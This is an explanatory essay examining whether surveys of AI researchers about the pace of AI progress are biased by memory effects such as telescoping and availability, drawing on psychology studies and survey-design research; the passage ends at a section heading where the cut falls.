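# Are expert judgments of the pace of AI progress distorted by salience and recency?

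## What experts are asked about AI progress, and what would count as distortion

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise requires human thought, such as translating a text or proving a theorem. Since at least 2009, researchers have surveyed AI specialists about how fast the field is moving and when machines will match people at all kinds of tasks. Nobody can directly measure how far away human-level AI is, so people in governments and companies who have to plan for it rely to some degree on these answers.

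The answers come from human judgment, and psychologists have found that people regularly misdate past events and tend to overrate whatever is vivid or new. An AI researcher who says that the field has sped up may be describing a real change in the field or just the events that come to mind most easily. Telling the two apart requires clear definitions, beginning with "pace of progress".

The pace of AI progress is how much AI capability improves per unit of time, on a stated scale. The choice of scale can change whether progress appears to be slowing. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 40% of words wrong at first, 20% two years later, 10% two years after that, and 5% after another two years. Progress has slowed if it is measured in percentage points, from 20 to 10 to 5, but it has been steady if it is measured in halvings of the error rate. A user who only wants a tool good enough for dictation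 might say that there was little progress until the last step, when the tool became usable. All three descriptions are valid, and when a survey question doesn't specify a scale, each respondent picks one without saying so.

### Four judgments

Surveys of AI experts collect four kinds of judgment, and commentators often run them together.

The simplest question is about acceleration. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a repeated survey of published AI researchers, respondents name the area of AI they have worked in longest, then say whether progress there was faster in the first or second half of their time in it. Katja Grace, John Salvatier and colleagues asked this in the 2016 round, which they reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Respondents who pick the second half perceive acceleration, but their answer doesn't show how much. A researcher who thinks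 progress became slightly faster gives the same answer as one who thinks it became ten times faster.

Another ESPAI question is about distance. As Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, word it, the respondent considers three points: where the area stood when they started working in it (A), where it has got to so far (B), and where it would need to be to attain human-level abilities (C). The respondent then estimates what share of the way from A to C the area has covered. This share is fractional progress:

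f = (B − A) / (C − A)

Grace and colleagues turn this estimate into a date by dividing the years worked by f, the fraction of the way the area has come. Someone who has spent 10 years in an area and thinks it has come a quarter of the way implies a total of 40 years, with 30 still to go. An answer of 40% would imply a total of 25 years, with 15 to go, so a modest change in a rough estimate halves the remaining time. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, so it gives too late a date for any area that is speeding up.

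Experts are also asked to compare AI with past inventions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how AI's effect on humanity by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. The possible answers range from a "technology of the year", such as the video recorder, through a "technology of the century", such as electricity or the automobile, to a "technology of the millennium", such as the printing press. These levels come from statistician and writer Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale.

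Headlines tend to report when experts expect advanced AI to arrive. ESPAI respondents estimate when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will be feasible, which Grace and colleagues define as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". A parallel question concerns "full automation of labor" (FAOL), when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents are given fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate how many years it will take to reach each one, while the other half are given fixed numbers of years and estimate the probabilities. Grace and colleagues use both forms because wording affected the answers in earlier rounds.

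These judgments could easily differ. A field may speed up and still have a very long way to go. Machines might become able to do every task while firms take decades to put them to use. Respondents to the HLMI question are told to consider feasibility and leave adoption aside, whereas a comparison with electricity is largely about adoption. The judgments also rely on memory to different degrees. A researcher who is asked which half of their career saw faster progress has little to go on except the past. Estimating fractional progress requires remembering the starting point and guessing the end point, and the guess may well be less reliable than the memory. No living researcher remembers the electrification of factories, so a comparison with electricity depends on what the respondent has read or absorbed about it. An arrival date can be based on almost anything, including a trend line, a theory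 of what current methods lack, or a colleague's opinion.

### Three surveys and the people who answer them

Robin Hanson, an economist who had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, started the smallest of the surveys in 2012, just after returning to a conference on probability in AI after two decades away from the field. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed how far the work he knew best had come in twenty years, relative to human-level abilities, and said whether he had noticed any acceleration. He put the same questions to a few other people at the conference who had been in the field that long. Over the next five years he added others as he met them at a summit, at workshops and after talks. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), a table of the replies, lists fourteen named people besides the first few conference-goers. One of the fourteen studies human vision, and another answered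 for no particular subfield.

Hanson sampled people he happened to run into, so the results can't support fine statistics. The sample has two merits: the respondents look back over about twenty years, and in 2013 Hanson made explicit that he wanted them to judge each field as people had conceived of it at the start of that period. Without such a rule, a respondent can pick out the areas where AI did well and report only on those. The ESPAI question on fractional progress, as Grace and colleagues print it, has no equivalent rule.

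ESPAI is far larger. AI Impacts, a research project that Grace leads, invites researchers who published at leading AI venues in the previous year. The 2016 round had 352 respondents and the 2022 round had 738, with each round drawing on two machine-learning conferences. The 2023 round covered five conferences and a journal. The team found working email addresses for 18,459 authors, and 2,778 of them (15%) responded. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of the 2024 round.

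Two features of the recruitment guard against a sample of enthusiasts. First, the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, which gave people with strong views on AI's dangers little to react to. Second, the team offered payment. In a 2023 pilot, a group offered $50 responded at a substantially higher rate than a group offered nothing, and the team then extended the offer to everyone. It later compared random samples of people who had and hadn't replied. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in industry were also underrepresented.

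The first of those gaps matters for memory because heavily cited authors have usually worked in the field longer. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for five years, so that person's "first half" and "second half" are each about two and a half years long, a much shorter period to recall than Hanson's twenty years.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) kept almost all of the questions from earlier rounds, so answers can be compared over time. But each round surveys a new set of authors, so a change in the average answer may be partly due to a change in who responded. Grace and colleagues did find, however, that the 2023 respondents from the two original conferences held much the same opinions as the rest.

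LEAP avoids that difficulty because it follows the same people over time. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the panel in June 2025 and plans to send it questions every month until 2028. The institute chose more than 300 experts based on their standing, including highly cited computer scientists, economists (most of them professors), technical staff at AI companies, and policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who have top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the US public. Panelists give written reasons for their forecasts. Many questions concern events that anyone will be able to check, so the institute can eventually score the answers.

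### Salience, recency and distortion

Salience is how strongly an event draws attention and comes to mind, regardless of how important it is. A chatbot that millions of people try in a week is salient, while a change to a training method that makes the next five systems possible may go unnoticed outside a few laboratories. A recency effect is the habit of giving recent events or data more weight than they deserve as evidence.

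The last few words of that definition are important. Suppose a commuter's bus ride took 30 minutes for years, but has taken 50 since last Monday, when the city closed a bridge for repairs. If she predicts 50 minutes for tomorrow, she is ignoring years of experience in favour of one week, and she is right, because the bridge is still closed. If yesterday's ride had instead taken 50 minutes because the bus broke down, making the same prediction from that ride would be a recency effect. Her reasoning could be the same in both cases, but only the bridge closure helps predict tomorrow's ride.

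AI surveys pose the same problem on a larger scale. The 2023 ESPAI took place in October, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT. That year, two open letters on AI safety were widely publicised and the first serious moves towards regulation began. If a researcher changed an estimate that autumn, the change alone can't show whether they had learned something from the new systems or were reacting to the publicity around them.

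Hence the need for a yardstick. Distortion, as the term is used here, is a systematic gap between a judgment and the best available yardstick. It differs from random error, and a little notation makes the difference plain. Write each person's answer as

answer = yardstick + b + e

where b is a lean that all respondents share and e is an individual slip, too high for some and too low for others. Averaging over many people shrinks the slips; a sample four times as large cuts their effect on the average by half. It does nothing to b. Grace and colleagues point out that averages of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate, which is true as far as e goes. If thousands of researchers lived through the same eventful year and all lean the same way because of it, a bigger survey will only report the lean more precisely.

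How we can check experts' judgments for distortion depends on what they were asked. We can compare judgments about acceleration with records of what AI systems could do at given dates, and judgments about the size of past inventions with the work of economic historians. We can't check an arrival forecast until the event happens or fails to happen on time, though we can check shorter-range forecasts by the same people sooner. Estimates of fractional progress are hard to check because nobody has measured where point C lies.

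### The charge in four premises

Stated as an argument, the charge that salience and recency distort expert judgment runs like this:

1. People misjudge the date and size of events in systematic ways.
2. Expert answers about AI rest on the same kind of memory.
3. The resulting error is sizable against a yardstick and runs in one direction.
4. The error carries over into forecasts.

The argument needs all four. If it fails, the experts could still be wrong, because surveys can go wrong for reasons unrelated to memory. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives two such reasons. Researchers who are hopeful about the field may be more likely to take part, and the wording of a question can change the replies substantially.

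The claim about people in general can be tested with experiments in which the true dates and sizes are known. It would fail if the errors scattered evenly around the truth, or if their direction reversed with small changes in procedure. The main case to examine is telescoping, in which people date events as more recent or more remote than they were.

It is harder to establish whether experts draw on the same kind of memory. A researcher might instead answer from a record, such as benchmark tables and published papers. Grace and colleagues estimate that the median respondent finished the 2023 survey in 16 minutes, which leaves little time to look anything up, but a specialist may already know the record well. Watching people answer would give better evidence. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) describes test sessions in which respondents talked aloud while they took the survey. AI Impacts used the sessions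 to improve the wording, but the same method could show whether people recall episodes or trends. The written reasons that LEAP collects could also help show this. It would count against this premise if specialists dated the milestones of their own area accurately, or if reminding them of older advances did not change their answers.

The charge is that salience and recency push expert judgments towards a faster pace and a larger effect. This claim about the size and direction of the error would be refuted if respondents said that progress sped up and measurements on a reasonable scale showed that it did. It would also be refuted if experts underestimated the pace, perhaps because they had grown used to the rate of an earlier decade. They would be just as mistaken as experts carried away by the news, but in the opposite direction. Errors in both directions, varying with the question, would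 also defeat the claim.

Even if salience and recency distort experts' judgments of how fast the field has moved, they may not distort experts' forecasts. A researcher may exaggerate how much the field has sped up but base an arrival date on something else, such as the problems that remain unsolved. In that case, people who report acceleration would give much the same dates as people who don't. Evidence that forecasts moved only when informative results came in, and stayed there afterwards, would also count against the premise. So would evidence that forecasts whose dates have passed predicted slower progress than occurred, rather than faster.

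## How people misdate past events

Psychologists call it forward telescoping when people date an event as more recent than it was, because a telescope makes distant things look close. Backward telescoping is dating an event as earlier than it was.

Misdating an event is different from forgetting it. If a family repaired its roof in February but tells an interviewer that it did so in March, it has misdated the repair; if it doesn't mention the repair, it has forgotten it. Forgetting lowers the number of events that people report, while misdating moves events from one period to another without changing the total. Both matter when a researcher tries to judge which half of a career saw faster progress. Forgetting milestones from the first half, or misdating them to the second, would make the field appear to have sped up.

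### Misdating and forgetting in household surveys

Government statisticians took an early interest in these errors because they rely on households to report what they spent and when. In *A Study of Response Errors in Expenditures Data from Household Interviews*, Neter and Waksberg (1964) analysed a US Census Bureau experiment on home alterations and repairs. Households dated significantly more spending too recently than too early, so the net effect was forward telescoping. They also forgot more small jobs than large ones when interviewers asked about three months instead of one, reporting substantially fewer small jobs but almost as many large ones.

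Neter and Waksberg also found that, for the most recent month, households asked to cover six months reported substantially fewer jobs than households asked to cover only one. The memories were equally fresh in both groups, so the longer task itself must have led households to leave out some jobs. A question about a whole career covers far more than six months, so respondents may leave out recent events as well as old ones.

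Hospital records allow a more direct check. *Investigating the effect of recall period on estimates of inpatient out-of-pocket expenditure* (Le, Flores and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 1,397 households in a rural district of Hanoi, recruited from a hospital's list of inpatients, about hospital stays in the past 6 or 12 months. Households put 70% of the stays they reported in the right month. They moved few stays in either direction, although forward telescoping rose slightly for stays more than eight months back. Forgetting was a larger problem, as households didn't mention about 30% of the matched stays. The study may slightly overstate how well people remember dates, because respondents could consult their own papers and the researchers matched each reported stay to the nearest recorded date.

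The best-known results on dating older events come from *Memory for time* (Janssen, Chessa and Murre, 2006), in which people dated news stories. The study found a small backward telescoping effect for recent news and a large forward effect for remote news. According to *Telescoping effect*, a Wikenigma encyclopedia entry that quotes the paper, people made almost no errors on average for events of the last 100 days. They put events between 100 and 1,000 days old too far back, and events more than 1,000 days old too close to the present. The average error was therefore near zero again at about three years.

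That turning point may depend on how researchers ask. *Multidimensional assessment of time perception along the continuum of Alzheimer's Disease* (2023) reports more forward telescoping for public events over a year old than for those of the past year, in both patients and healthy people. It found no backward telescoping of recent events, but the researchers scored answers by broad period rather than by day or month, which they note could have hidden a small shift.

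### Do vivid events seem more recent?

Psychologists disagree about why people misdate events. One explanation is that people who can't recall a date may judge it by how much they remember about the event. Because people generally remember less as time passes, they conclude that an event they remember in detail is recent. Brown, Rips and Shevell (1982), in *Temporal Judgments About Natural Events*, call this the accessibility principle. It is closely related to availability, the habit of judging how common or important something is by how easily examples come to mind. Judging dates this way leads to errors when an event is memorable for some reason other than its age, such as heavy news coverage.

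Brown and colleagues tested whether more memorable events seem more recent. They used 19 pairs of events from 1973 to 1980, matching the two events in each pair as closely as possible for date and content. Two judges who didn't know the hypothesis rated how memorable the events were. Fifteen students then heard all 38 events in random order and rated each one from 0 (old) to 9 (recent). The more memorable events averaged 5.7 and the less memorable ones 5.1, although the more memorable events were very slightly older. One pair was two DC-10 airliner crashes, in Chicago in May 1979 and in Antarctica that November. The students gave the Chicago crash 7.1 and the later, less memorable one 5.5.

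The average gap of 0.6 points is modest, equal to between six months and a year if the students spread the scale evenly over the years since 1970. The gap was statistically significant when Brown and colleagues treated either the students or the events as a random sample, but it fell short of the usual threshold when they treated both that way, so it might not appear with a different set of events.

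Their second experiment used 40 front-page stories from eight days in January 1982. Some participants wrote down everything they could remember about each story, while others rated how recent it was. The number of facts recalled correlated with the recency ratings at 0.68 to 0.80, depending on the delay between the events and the test. The true date correlated with the ratings at only 0.18 to 0.41. This is weaker support for the accessibility principle than it appears, because the stories' true dates hardly differed and participants had little to go on except how much they remembered. Respondents dating milestones spread over ten years would have much more to go on.

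### How unbiased errors can produce too many recent events

*Telescoping is not time compression* (Rubin and Baddeley, 1989) explains why people place too many events in the recent past, without assuming that remembered dates shift in one direction. In the study, psychologists recalled and dated research talks held by university departments over a two-year interval. The size of their dating errors grew by 0.4 days for each day that had passed since the talk, or nearly five months per year.

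In their model, these errors are unbiased, so a person is as likely to date a talk too early as too late. People who list the talks of the past few months will still include too many, because errors are larger for older talks and people misdate some of them into that period. They can't do the same with future talks, which haven't happened yet. The model also allows for forgetting, which removes more of the older talks than the recent ones.

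Some invented numbers show how this works. Ask someone which talks took place in the past 150 days, and consider two talks that are each 50 days from the cut-off, one 100 days ago and one 200 days ago. Suppose that dating errors follow a bell curve whose standard deviation is 0.4 times the age of the talk, which is 40 days for the newer talk and 80 days for the older one. Then:

- the newer talk drops out of the period if the person dates it more than 50 days too early, which has a probability of about 11%;
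- the older talk gets in if the person dates it more than 50 days too late, which has a probability of about 27%.

Forgetting reduces this difference but does not eliminate it. Suppose the person remembers half of the talks from 100 days ago and a third of those from 200 days ago. Out of 100 talks of each age, the person misdates about five of the newer ones as too old for the list and about nine of the older ones as recent enough to include. The list therefore contains too many "recent" talks, even though each estimate is unbiased.

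In the colloquia study, people's dating errors leaned towards the middle of the interval: they placed old talks too late and recent talks too early. The limits of a period can produce this pattern on their own. Someone who knows when the period began won't date a talk from its first week much too early, and nobody will place last week's talk in the future. The psychologists Janellen Huttenlocher, Larry Hedges and Vincent Prohaska are known for explaining dating errors by such boundaries. A shift towards the middle would not by itself favour either half of a career, because each half would lose some events to the other and gain some from it.

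Boundaries don't seem to explain everything. Psychologists had 200 people date 64 news events, with different limits for each of four groups. Moving the boundary further back reduced forward telescoping, as the boundary explanation predicts. But when the researchers removed guesses, the boundaries no longer affected forward telescoping, and backward telescoping became much smaller. Guessing may therefore cause much of the backward telescoping, while forward telescoping may have some other source.

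Vividness is one possible explanation. If it shifts dates, people should date vivid events later than dull events of the same age, whereas under the Rubin and Baddeley model, in which errors are unbiased, there should be no such difference. Kumar, Hangal and Rosen (2019), in *Autobiographical recall of personally familiar names and temporal information in e-mails*, asked 44 people to name the month in which they had written particular e-mails from the past year. Errors that placed an e-mail too late were larger for older e-mails. People were also more likely to date an e-mail too late than too early when it contained more emotional language. This fits the vividness explanation, although Kumar and colleagues had not predicted the direction of the effect.

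They also suggest that the one-year limit alone does not easily explain why forward errors grow steadily with age. That argument is weak, because someone who picked months at random would also make larger forward errors on older messages. An e-mail from eleven months ago can be misdated towards the present by many more months than one from last month.

Evidence from longer periods gives less support to the vividness explanation. In *If My Memory Serves Me Well*, Storms (2024) tested himself on 2,542 events from 24 years of his own diary. He was wrong by 545 days on average, but he dated almost as many events too recently (1,196) as too far back (1,289). He also compared events by how salient they seemed to him. He dated once-in-a-lifetime events 440 days too recently on average, as the vividness explanation predicts, but he also dated everyday, weekly events 404 days too recently, and there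 was no trend across the salience levels in between. The study covers only one man's memory, and his salience ratings were not very stable. When he rated 50 entries again more than a year later, the correlation with his earlier ratings was only 0.48.

Vividness may even help people date events accurately. For *When did this happen?*, Neusar and Rubínová (2022) recruited couples and had one partner secretly supply dated events from the other's life. Among 40 people who dated events from three to five years earlier, vivid memories tended to be dated more accurately. People could still date vivid events slightly too recently, but a shift of several months, as Brown and colleagues' first experiment suggests, would not move most milestones across the midpoint of a ten-year career.

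### The ten-year career

Dating errors affect a comparison between two halves of a career only when they move an event across the midpoint. The example below uses invented numbers to show how large the effect can be.

Suppose a field had 10 milestones in the first half of a researcher's ten years and 10 in the second, so that the true ratio is 1. The researcher remembers 9 of the recent milestones and 6 of the earlier ones. They date a quarter of the remembered earlier milestones too late, which moves 1.5 of them into the second half, and a tenth of the recent ones too early, which moves 0.9 the other way. (Fractions make sense here as averages over many researchers.) The larger share for older milestones is in line with Rubin and Baddeley's finding that dating errors grow with age. The counts are then:

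second half = 9 − 0.9 + 1.5 = 9.6

first half = 6 − 1.5 + 0.9 = 5.4

The researcher counts nearly 1.8 times as many milestones in the second half as in the first, although the field moved at a constant pace. The table shows the effect of each cause separately and adds a case in which the misdating is in the opposite direction.

| Case (invented numbers) | Second half | First half | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
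| True record | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Misdating only | 11.5 | 8.5 | 1.35 |
| Forgetting only | 9 | 6 | 1.50 |
| Forgetting and misdating | 9.6 | 5.4 | 1.78 |
| Forgetting, with the misdating shares swapped | 7.35 | 7.65 | 0.96 |

Forgetting contributes more than misdating to the false acceleration in this example, so the result depends heavily on how many early milestones researchers forget. In the home-repair experiment, when people had to recall a longer period, they forgot mostly small jobs. Milestones are large results by definition, so researchers may forget fewer of them. If researchers remembered 8 of the 10 early milestones instead of 6, with the same misdating shares, the ratio would fall from 1.78 to 1.46.

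In the swapped case, which illustrates backward telescoping, the researcher dates a quarter of the recent milestones too early and only a tenth of the earlier ones too late. Forgetting and misdating now bias the estimated pace in opposite directions and almost cancel out, so the researcher would report a steady pace or even a slight slowdown.

Which case is more realistic depends on the length of the respondent's career. After ten years in a field, the midpoint is five years ago, where Janssen and colleagues found forward telescoping. But the median respondent to the 2023 ESPAI had only five years to look back on, so the midpoint was about 910 days ago, within the range of 100 to 1,000 days in which people put events too far back. That respondent would tend to place milestones from just inside the second half in the first, and so understate any acceleration. If the same pattern holds for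 AI milestones, misdating would push respondents with long careers towards reporting acceleration and many with short careers away from it.

All of this assumes that respondents judge pace by recalling milestones and dating them. They may go by a general impression instead, and it isn't clear that misdating affects such impressions. *The Passage of Years* (2021), a paper on how fast the years seem to go by, notes that no studies had systematically examined how telescoping relates to any measure of people's experience of time. The perceived pace of a field is a different matter, but whether misdating affects it is equally untested.

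### What survey researchers do about it

The remedy most closely linked with Neter and Waksberg's experiment is bounded recall. Interviewers visit a household twice and begin the second interview by going over what the household reported in the first, so the respondent is less likely to report an old repair again as a new one. *Response Effects in Surveys* (1974) also discusses prompts that help people remember and the use of written records. Prompts can bring back forgotten events, but some of those may belong to an earlier period. Bounded recall keeps earlier events out but does not help people remember what they have forgotten.

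Bounded recall reduces errors at the start of a period, so it would do little for the career question. Researchers know when they started in their field, and the errors that matter are events placed on the wrong side of the midpoint. Landmark events are more useful there. In five experiments with 1,694 people, psychologists marked the start of the period with a memorable event instead of a length of time. Using the first major eruption of Mount St. Helens significantly reduced forward telescoping in reports of crime. Landmarks from people's own lives helped similarly, and New Year's Day also reduced the error substantially. Part of the benefit, but not all, seems to have come from people knowing the dates of these landmarks fairly precisely.

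In calendar methods, respondents first write their own landmarks on a timeline, such as a house move or the birth of a child, then place other events around them. Neusar and Rubínová cite several earlier studies in which such methods improved recall. Changing the form of the answer is an even simpler remedy. Janssen and colleagues found that people were more accurate when they gave a date, such as "July 2004", than when they said how long ago something happened.

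A survey of AI researchers could apply these findings with little extra effort. It could name the midpoint of each respondent's career as a calendar year and ask for a few dated milestones from before and after that year before asking about the pace of progress. Respondents would ideally supply the milestones themselves, because a list would influence which advances came to mind.

### Do specialists date events in their own field better?

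Professional knowledge doesn't remove dating errors. The people who misdated academic talks in Rubin and Baddeley's study were psychologists, and the researchers replicated their findings with talks that the participants had given themselves. Storms, a professor of cognitive psychology who studies memory, misdated events from his work by an average of 461 days. That was somewhat better than his average error of 545 days for the whole diary, but much worse than his average of 269 days for events involving his children.

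People date an event more accurately when they can connect it to something with a known date. Neusar and Rubínová found that dates were more accurate when people already knew the date, when they could link the event directly to a landmark, and when they were confident in their answer. They also cite earlier work in which 80% of the dates that people said they knew were correct, although people know the dates of fewer than a fifth of the events they have experienced. Isolated events are much harder to date. *Memory for the Time of "60 Minutes" Stories and News Events* describes an experiment with items from a weekly television programme, which viewers could not easily link to other events of the time. People could tell the dates of these items apart for only the last month or two, but they dated ordinary news events accurately over the whole period studied.

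AI milestones resemble news events more than isolated television items. Papers and product launches have dates, and a researcher may remember that a result came out during their doctorate or just before they changed jobs. Departmental talks offer fewer such links, so errors as large as those in the colloquia study are probably an upper estimate for the best-known advances, though they may be more realistic for the many smaller ones.

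A specialist's knowledge could also change the direction of the error. *1995 Feels So Close Yet So Far* reports three studies in which an event felt more distant when people could think of many related events since then. Unrelated events did not have this effect. A speech-recognition researcher who can name a dozen advances since an early breakthrough may therefore feel that it happened longer ago than an outsider does, which would counteract forward telescoping. But specialists probably guess less often, and the experiment with 64 news events suggests that guessing causes much of the backward error, so their remaining errors could be mostly forward.

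None of these studies had AI researchers date AI milestones. ESPAI could ask respondents to date ten advances in their own area and compare their errors with their answers on acceleration. If misdating explains reports of a speed-up, the researchers who report one should be the ones who date early advances too late.

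## Why vivid and recent events seem larger and more frequent

A researcher who dates every milestone correctly can still misjudge how fast a field has moved by giving too much weight to the advances that come to mind most easily. Psychologists have studied this kind of error since the 1970s, mostly with lists of words and names, and later with questions about world history.

### Judging by what comes to mind

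Tversky and Kahneman (1973) argued in *Availability* that how easily examples come to mind, which they called availability, is usually a good guide to how common something is, because common things are generally easier to remember. In one of their ten studies, people had seven seconds to estimate how many examples of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could name in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the average estimates correlated at 0.93 with the numbers people actually produced. Errors arise when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

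Fame can make a group seem larger by making its members easier to remember. Tversky and Kahneman played people recorded lists of 39 names. Each list had 19 very famous people of one sex, such as Richard Nixon or Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous people of the other. Listeners asked to write down the names recalled an average of 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the others. A separate group judged whether the list contained more men or more women, and 80 of the 99 people wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

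Their better-known study of letters is weaker evidence. Tversky and Kahneman chose five letters, K, L, N, R and V, that appear more often in third place in a word than at the start. Of 152 people, 105 thought that most of these letters appear more often at the start. But in the word count the researchers used, only eight consonants are more frequent in third place, so someone who always answered "first" would be right about most consonants. When the psychologists Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer later tested a wider range of letters, people's estimates roughly followed the true frequencies, and availability did not explain the errors.

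Familiarity with the material doesn't necessarily help. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment in which six editors of a student publication judged whether letter pairs appeared more often at the beginning or the end of words in their own writing. All six leaned towards the beginning, thinking, for example, that more of their words began with "re" than ended with it. Specialists who judge the output of their own field are in a similar position.

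The same paper also describes an error in the opposite direction, in which people can underestimate quantities that grow by multiplication. People had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median guess was 512 when the sequence started with 1 and 2,250 when it started with 8, but the answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from the result, which gives little idea of how quickly the product grows. If AI capability compounds in a similar way, a researcher who extrapolates from a first impression will expect too little progress, even if recent advances come to mind too easily.

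### The examples or the ease of finding them

In the study of famous names, people found the famous names easier to remember and also remembered more of them. Either fact could explain their wrong answers. They might have relied on the feeling of ease, as Tversky and Kahneman believed, or judged the list by the names they remembered, too many of which were famous.

In *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991) tested whether people judge by the content of what they recall or by how easily they recall it. They asked 40 students to describe either 6 or 12 occasions on which they had behaved either assertively or unassertively. Earlier tests had shown that most students could easily produce eight or nine examples but struggled to produce more than ten. The students then rated their own assertiveness. Describing 12 assertive occasions rather than 6 should make students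 feel more assertive if they judge by content, but less assertive if they judge by ease, because 12 examples are hard to recall.

The students' ratings of their own assertiveness tracked how easily they could recall examples. On a ten-point scale, those who had described six assertive acts averaged 6.3, and those who had described twelve averaged 5.2. For unassertive acts the pattern reversed, with averages of 5.2 after six examples and 6.2 after twelve. This crossover just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but in a second experiment, with 158 students, it was significant, though the differences were smaller. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) describe a third experiment, in which people could blame their difficulty on distracting music. Those people rated themselves as more assertive after twelve examples than after six, as if they had discounted the difficulty and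 judged by the number of examples instead.

Hundreds of later studies used the same design. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 582 results from 142 papers and found a medium-sized effect. They estimated that publication bias, the tendency for successful experiments to be published more often than failed ones, could account for up to a third of it. They also found that the feeling of ease explained only a third to a half of the effect under the standard conditions.

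*Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (Replication Index, 2021) reanalyses the same data and finds that the effect falls almost to zero when larger studies are given more weight. It attributes a good part of the original estimate to seven results from groups of fewer than ten people. The article reaches a similar conclusion from a new collection of 128 published tests. Of these, 83% were statistically significant, but the pattern of results implies that only about 8% would be significant if every test had been published.

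Direct replications of the 1991 experiment have also failed. Replication Index reports that one with a nationally representative sample of 1,323 people found no effect. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer found none in a replication with 661 people, and in their three related studies, ease of recall did not affect eyewitnesses' confidence. In three of these four studies, participants found the longer task harder, but the difficulty did not affect their judgments.

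Schwarz (2021) maintains that hundreds of experiments document the consequences of felt ease and difficulty. But that count means little if failed experiments go unpublished, so the large replications deserve more weight. Felt ease may still matter when people have little other information, and Replication Index identifies studies of how expensive a shop seems as a plausible example. AI researchers judging their own area have plenty of other information, and Weingarten and Hutchinson cite work suggesting that experts rely less on such feelings.

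However, experts' judgments could be distorted even if the feeling of ease plays no part. A researcher who has forgotten more of the older advances than of the recent ones will give too much weight to recent progress, whether remembering felt easy or hard. Schwarz and colleagues quote the psychologist Shelley Taylor's objection that explaining availability by what people recall makes it rather trivial, since people always judge from what comes to mind. But the experiment with famous names is good evidence that judging this way can produce large errors.

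How to write a survey depends on whether people judge a period by what they recall or by how easily they recall it. Suppose a questionnaire asks researchers to list a dozen advances from the first half of their career before they compare the two halves. If they judge by what they recall, the list makes the first half seem fuller, but if they judge by ease, the struggle to complete the list makes that half seem emptier. Asking for two or three advances from each half avoids the problem.

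### Which events people call important

Studies that ask people to judge the importance of historical events can show a pattern of attention, but they can't prove that the pattern is mistaken, because importance has no correct value to check the judgments against, unlike the number of names on a tape.

The psychologist James Liu and his collaborators (2005) asked students in six Asian and six Western samples to name the most important events and people in world history. More than two thirds of the answers came from the past hundred years. *Representing World History in the 21st Century* (Liu, Paez and colleagues, 2009) extended the survey to about 1,600 students in 12 more countries, including China, India, Russia and Brazil. Each student named seven events they would teach in a seminar on world history and the five most influential people born in the last thousand years. 72% of the events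 and 78% of the people were from the past century.

Schooling is an obvious possible explanation, because history courses may dwell on the twentieth century. Liu and colleagues included East Timor partly for this reason, since war and oppression had severely disrupted its students' education. They collected answers between 2003 and 2006, when textbooks could hardly have covered the invasion of Iraq. Students in at least six countries nevertheless named George W. Bush among the most important people of the millennium. They must have picked him because of the news and conversation. Few historians would now include him, so his selection is the closest thing in the study to a demonstrable recency effect.

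The students favoured events from the past century, but not simply the most recent ones. The event they named most often was the Second World War, which ended some forty years before most of them were born.

Another study shows more clearly that memorable events need not be recent. Schuman and Scott (1989), in *Generations and Collective Memories*, asked a national sample of American adults to name one or two especially important national or world events or changes from the past fifty years. People tended to choose events from their adolescence and early adulthood. Schuman and Rodgers (2004), in *Cohorts, Chronology, and Collective Memories*, reanalysed the answers, collected from 1,410 people in 1985. They found that people who had been between 12 and 29 when President Kennedy was shot in 1963 had about three times the odds of naming the assassination as everyone else. Those who had been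 about 18 named it most often. People already past their twenties in 1963 rarely named it, though they remembered the day as well.

A similar survey in 2000 found much the same for Kennedy. *Generational Memory and the Critical Period*, which draws on nine American surveys and others from six countries, considers whether recency could explain such results, since young people's formative years are also recent. It concludes that the evidence on recalled events largely supports a special role for youth. However, Corning and Schuman found in *Generations and Collective Memory* that epochal events such as revolutions override the effect of age.

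The tendency to give extra weight to events from one's formative years could easily make AI researchers less likely to believe that progress is accelerating. Someone who began a doctorate in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, may always regard that result as the field's biggest advance. The effect would favour the first half of a long career, because the formative years fall there. It might favour neither half of a career of only five years, since both may be formative.

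Schuman and Rodgers also found that 3.5% of Americans in 1985 named computers as one of their two important developments. By 2000 the figure for computers and the internet was 9.9%, a sensible increase given that about half of households had acquired a computer in those fifteen years. Within months of the attacks of 11 September 2001, it fell to 4.8%, though computers had not lost half their importance. Part of the fall was due to crowding, because respondents could name only two events and 47% named the attacks. The collapse of internet stocks may also have contributed, since mentions had been declining before September.

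Mentions of the Second World War rose over the same months, from 19.7% to 28.2%, which crowding can't explain. Schuman and Rodgers point to the many commentators who compared the attacks with Pearl Harbor; a sixty-year-old event became more salient because something in the news resembled it. Among people they interviewed twice, six months apart, 61% of those who first named the Second World War gave the same answer again, compared with only 18% of those who first named computers. A person's answer about the importance of a technology may therefore depend a good deal on the month they are asked.

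### How a list can create acceleration

Lists of great inventions and discoveries overrepresent recent ones, just as the students' lists overrepresented recent events. This can make a constant rate of progress look like a smooth curve of acceleration.

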